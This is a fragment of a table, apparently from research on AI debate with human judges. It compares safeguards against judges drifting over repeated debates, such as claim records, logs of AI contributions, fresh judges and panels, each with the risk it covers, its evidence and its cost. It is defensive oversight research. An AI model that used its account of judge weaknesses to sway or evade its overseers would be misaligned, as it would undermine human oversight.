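|---|---|---|---|
| Claim record, shown when the subject recurs | Forgetting the source or the objection | Indirect: structured notes helped mock jurors on the same day | A few minutes per debate, and a reliable search by subject |
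| Automatic log of AI contributions | Mistaking an AI's idea for one's own | Writers expected it to help them disclose AI use; its effect on memory is unknown | Little effort, but no reasons for doubt |
| Fresh judge for every debate | Every route from an earlier debate | Reasoning only | About four times the hours in the example, and lost expertise |
| Linked questions to different judges | Every route from the linked debates | Reasoning only | Finding the links in advance, and enough specialists |
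| Panel that heard the same earlier debates | None: it reduces independent mistakes but magnifies shared drift | Calculation | Three times the judging hours |
| Panel that heard different debates | Drift in a minority of members | Calculation; a mock-jury experiment suggests that discussion could weaken it | Three times the judging hours, and careful scheduling |
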